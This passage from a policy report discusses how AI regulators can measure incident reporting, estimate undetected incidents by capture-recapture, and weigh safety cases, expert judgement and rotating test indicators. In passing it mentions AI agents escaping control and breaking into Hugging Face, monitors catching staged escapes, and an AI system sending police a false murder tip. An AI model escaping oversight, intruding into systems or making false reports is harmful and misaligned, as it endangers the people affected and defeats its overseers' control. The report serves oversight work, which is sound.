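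An industry-wide rate would also have hidden where late reporting was concentrated. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4 percent of those about the riskiest class of device were late, compared with 6.9 percent for the safest class. For the same reason, an AI regulator should publish the rate for each company and separate the most serious incidents from the rest.

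The specification tries to avoid two weaknesses in the FDA's data. Manufacturers themselves supply the date they learned of an event, and events they never report are missing from the denominator. MedTech Dive adds that the database doesn't identify reports subject to a stricter five-day deadline for urgent dangers, so nobody can use it to calculate how often manufacturers meet that deadline.

The companion figures show whether a company with a good on-time rate is slow to notice incidents or learns of most of them from outsiders. The share found by outsiders also needs careful interpretation, because a company that follows the good practice of paying researchers to report flaws will have a higher share.

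The main drawback is that assessors need access to companies' internal records. An assessor who can't read internal messages has to accept the company's account of when it first knew about an incident. Even full access wouldn't reveal incidents that left no record anyone recognised.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody found

If two groups search for incidents separately, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many incidents both missed. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals.

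Suppose a provider finds 40 incidents, outsiders find 25, and 10 are on both lists. Together they know of 40 + 25 − 10 = 55. The provider found 10 of the outsiders' 25, or 40 percent. If it found 40 percent of all incidents, its 40 are 40 percent of the total, so the total is 100. As a formula,

*N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100*

where *n₁* and *n₂* are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the overlap. About 45 incidents are therefore on neither list. If the provider reported 36 of its 40 incidents on time, its rate would be 90 percent of the incidents it found but only 36 percent of the estimated total.

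The estimate is rough because the overlap is small. A common correction for small numbers adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives (41 × 26 ÷ 11) − 1, or about 96. The usual 95 percent interval around that figure runs from about 60 to 130. A regulator could conclude that some incidents are probably missing, but it shouldn't publish "45 unseen incidents" as fact.

The method has worked well on workplace deaths. Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022), in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, studied deaths at work in Norway from 2000 to 2003. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the register of causes of death had 141, with 98 appearing in both. The formula gives an estimate of 246 deaths, 32 more than the two registers contained together. Two further registers, of compensation and insurance claims, contained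 exactly 32 deaths that were missing from the first two. The exact match is partly luck, since pairing the inspectorate's list with the compensation register gave an estimate of 265, and all four registers may have missed some deaths.

### When the two sources are not independent

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. AI incidents could easily violate this assumption in either direction. In each row below, the two groups know of the same 55 incidents.

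| What happens | Provider's list | Outsiders' list | Overlap | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The groups search independently | 40 | 25 | 10 | 100 |
| Outsiders tell the provider about 10 incidents that it had missed | 50 | 25 | 20 | 63 |
| Outsiders leave out 5 of their incidents because the provider has already announced them | 40 | 20 | 5 | 160 |

Tip-offs increase the overlap between the lists, so the estimate of total incidents is too low and the provider seems to have found nearly all of them. This is the more worrying error, because responsible researchers normally tell a company about a flaw. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) compares it to setting aside some fish from one catch and adding them to the next. The remedy is to record how each incident reached each list and leave out those that one group passed to the other.

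Statistical models can allow for some kinds of dependence between sources, especially with a third source, but the data don't always determine which kind is present. Jones and colleagues estimated the number of people with serious drug problems in England from lists of people in treatment, under arrest and on probation. Four models fitted the data perfectly, and their estimates ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. Choosing between them required knowing how people moved from one list to another.

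The lists can also be dependent without any contact between the groups, because some incidents are easier for everyone to find. A chatbot's public blunder is likely to be on both lists, while an agent's misconduct in an internal test is unlikely to be on the outsiders' list. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that public databases also over-represent large, English-speaking companies. In *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a public catalogue of failures by AI agents, one research site supplied more records than any other source. An estimate based on such sources should cover only incidents in public products. For internal incidents, the second list could come from an embedded assessor who searches the company's records without seeing which incidents the company has already found.

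*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method on AI agents' actions. The test replayed recorded sessions while repeatedly cutting off and restarting the programs that delivered two of the logs. A third record showed the state of the agents' working environment at the end. With all three records, the 95 percent interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. With only the two logs, it did so in 10 of the runs. Both logs lost records during the same interruptions, so their overlap revealed little about what both had missed.

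The result is encouraging but comes from one test set-up, in which no agent tried to hide anything. Theodoro also excluded 23 runs because of technical faults, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97 to 90 percent. In simulations where the logs lost somewhat more of the actions that the final record couldn't show, the interval contained the true number only 19 percent of the time. It was barely wider than before, so its width didn't reveal the error. A regulator therefore has to check how the records are made before trusting the estimate.

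Incident indicators could be made more trustworthy by drawing on sources that fail for different reasons. Two searches of the same transcripts will both miss anything the transcripts don't contain. Records kept by the people or organizations an AI system contacted can fill such gaps. The Philadelphia police, for instance, found Claude's false murder tip in their own files once they knew to look.

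### Safety cases and expert judgement

A company could report every incident on time and still be unable to control its models. A safety case addresses this problem directly, with a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

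Suppose a developer claims that it would stop an escaped agent before the agent did serious harm, and cites as evidence that its monitors caught 98 of 100 staged escapes within ten minutes. The developer would have to explain why staged escapes resemble real ones and why ten minutes is soon enough. A reviewer could object that every test involved a single agent, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shared what they learned. An indicator would include the 98 percent figure but not the reviewer's objection.

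Companies can abuse safety cases too. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case written only to approve a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the work on frontier AI for using safety cases to justify releasing a finished model. Aircraft makers test planes before carrying passengers, but they also rely on safety decisions made throughout design. A good safety case begins with development and continues until the system is retired.

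The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers making a proper safety case do collect evidence about risks throughout development. This answers only part of the objection, because a company that writes a case for its own product still has a conclusion to defend. Reviewers should therefore also see the evidence against that conclusion, including failed tests.

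An expert has to judge whether the argument succeeds, and judgement is harder to game than a number. A company can't aim for a threshold when the expert may ask about anything. The expert can also consider facts that the rule's writers didn't anticipate.

The same freedom makes expert judgements harder to compare and challenge. A company accused of filing late can show a receipt, but one told that its safety case is "unconvincing" has nothing so definite to dispute, and its competitor may have had a more lenient reviewer. Experts can also make the same mistake as each other or trust a firm too much, as American nuclear regulators did with the operator of the Davis-Besse plant.

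AI researchers disagree about the same choice. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a former researcher at a leading developer called fixed red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another participant thought that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the risk that motivated it.

Regulators can make judgement easier to challenge by publishing the questions in advance and giving written reasons. They can also have experts record their views separately before conferring, as Murray and colleagues did in a study where one expert's estimate fell from 75 to 30 percent after a group discussion. Keeping both figures lets readers see the change and ask why.

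Whether a regulator should rely on numbers or expert judgement depends on the duty. Numbers are fairer than an expert's impression for checking facts, such as whether a report arrived by a deadline. But whether a company's tests were "state of the art" is a matter of opinion however it is measured, so a percentage would only hide the judgement. A regulator can also combine the two, for example by having experts examine any company whose detection times suddenly improve.

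### Keeping some indicators secret and retiring others

Regulators can make compliance indicators harder to game by not announcing which ones they will check. Suppose a company has ten duties and neglects three. If the regulator always examines the same three duties, the company can neglect three others without being caught. If the regulator picks three at random each year, its chance of examining at least one neglected duty that year is 1 − (7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8), or about 71 percent.

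The duties must stay public, since it would be unfair to punish a company for breaking a rule it could not have known. Only the choice of what to examine, or the exact test questions, should be secret, and the regulator can publish both afterwards so that the company can dispute the result. The questions may not stay secret until then, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can record them as they arrive. Each set may therefore be safe to use only once.

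Indicators also become less useful over time, even when nobody games them. The fictional KRI threshold in the 2025 framework was 60 percent on Cybench. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that by April 2026 the model was solving every Cybench challenge Anthropic tested it on. The score would still trigger level 3 security, but it could no longer show when a more capable model needed level 4. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months".

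Different models can look alike on a test if they all score close to the maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had this problem, which helped to hide that the version of Mythos released to selected organisations was much better at developing exploits. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that new tests include defenders who respond to the attack.

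A regulator should decide in advance when to retire an indicator. For instance, it could retire a test score once the leading models score above 90 percent, and a count of published safety frameworks once every developer has published one, though the legal duty to publish should remain.

Replacing tests frequently makes trends harder to see. If a model blocks 95 percent of attacks in an old test and a different model blocks 60 percent in a new one, the safeguards may be worse or the test may be harder. Running both tests on the same models for a year would help show which, but it would mean doing the work twice. A regulator could also keep a few simple indicators unchanged, such as the time from an incident to its detection, and rotate the rest.
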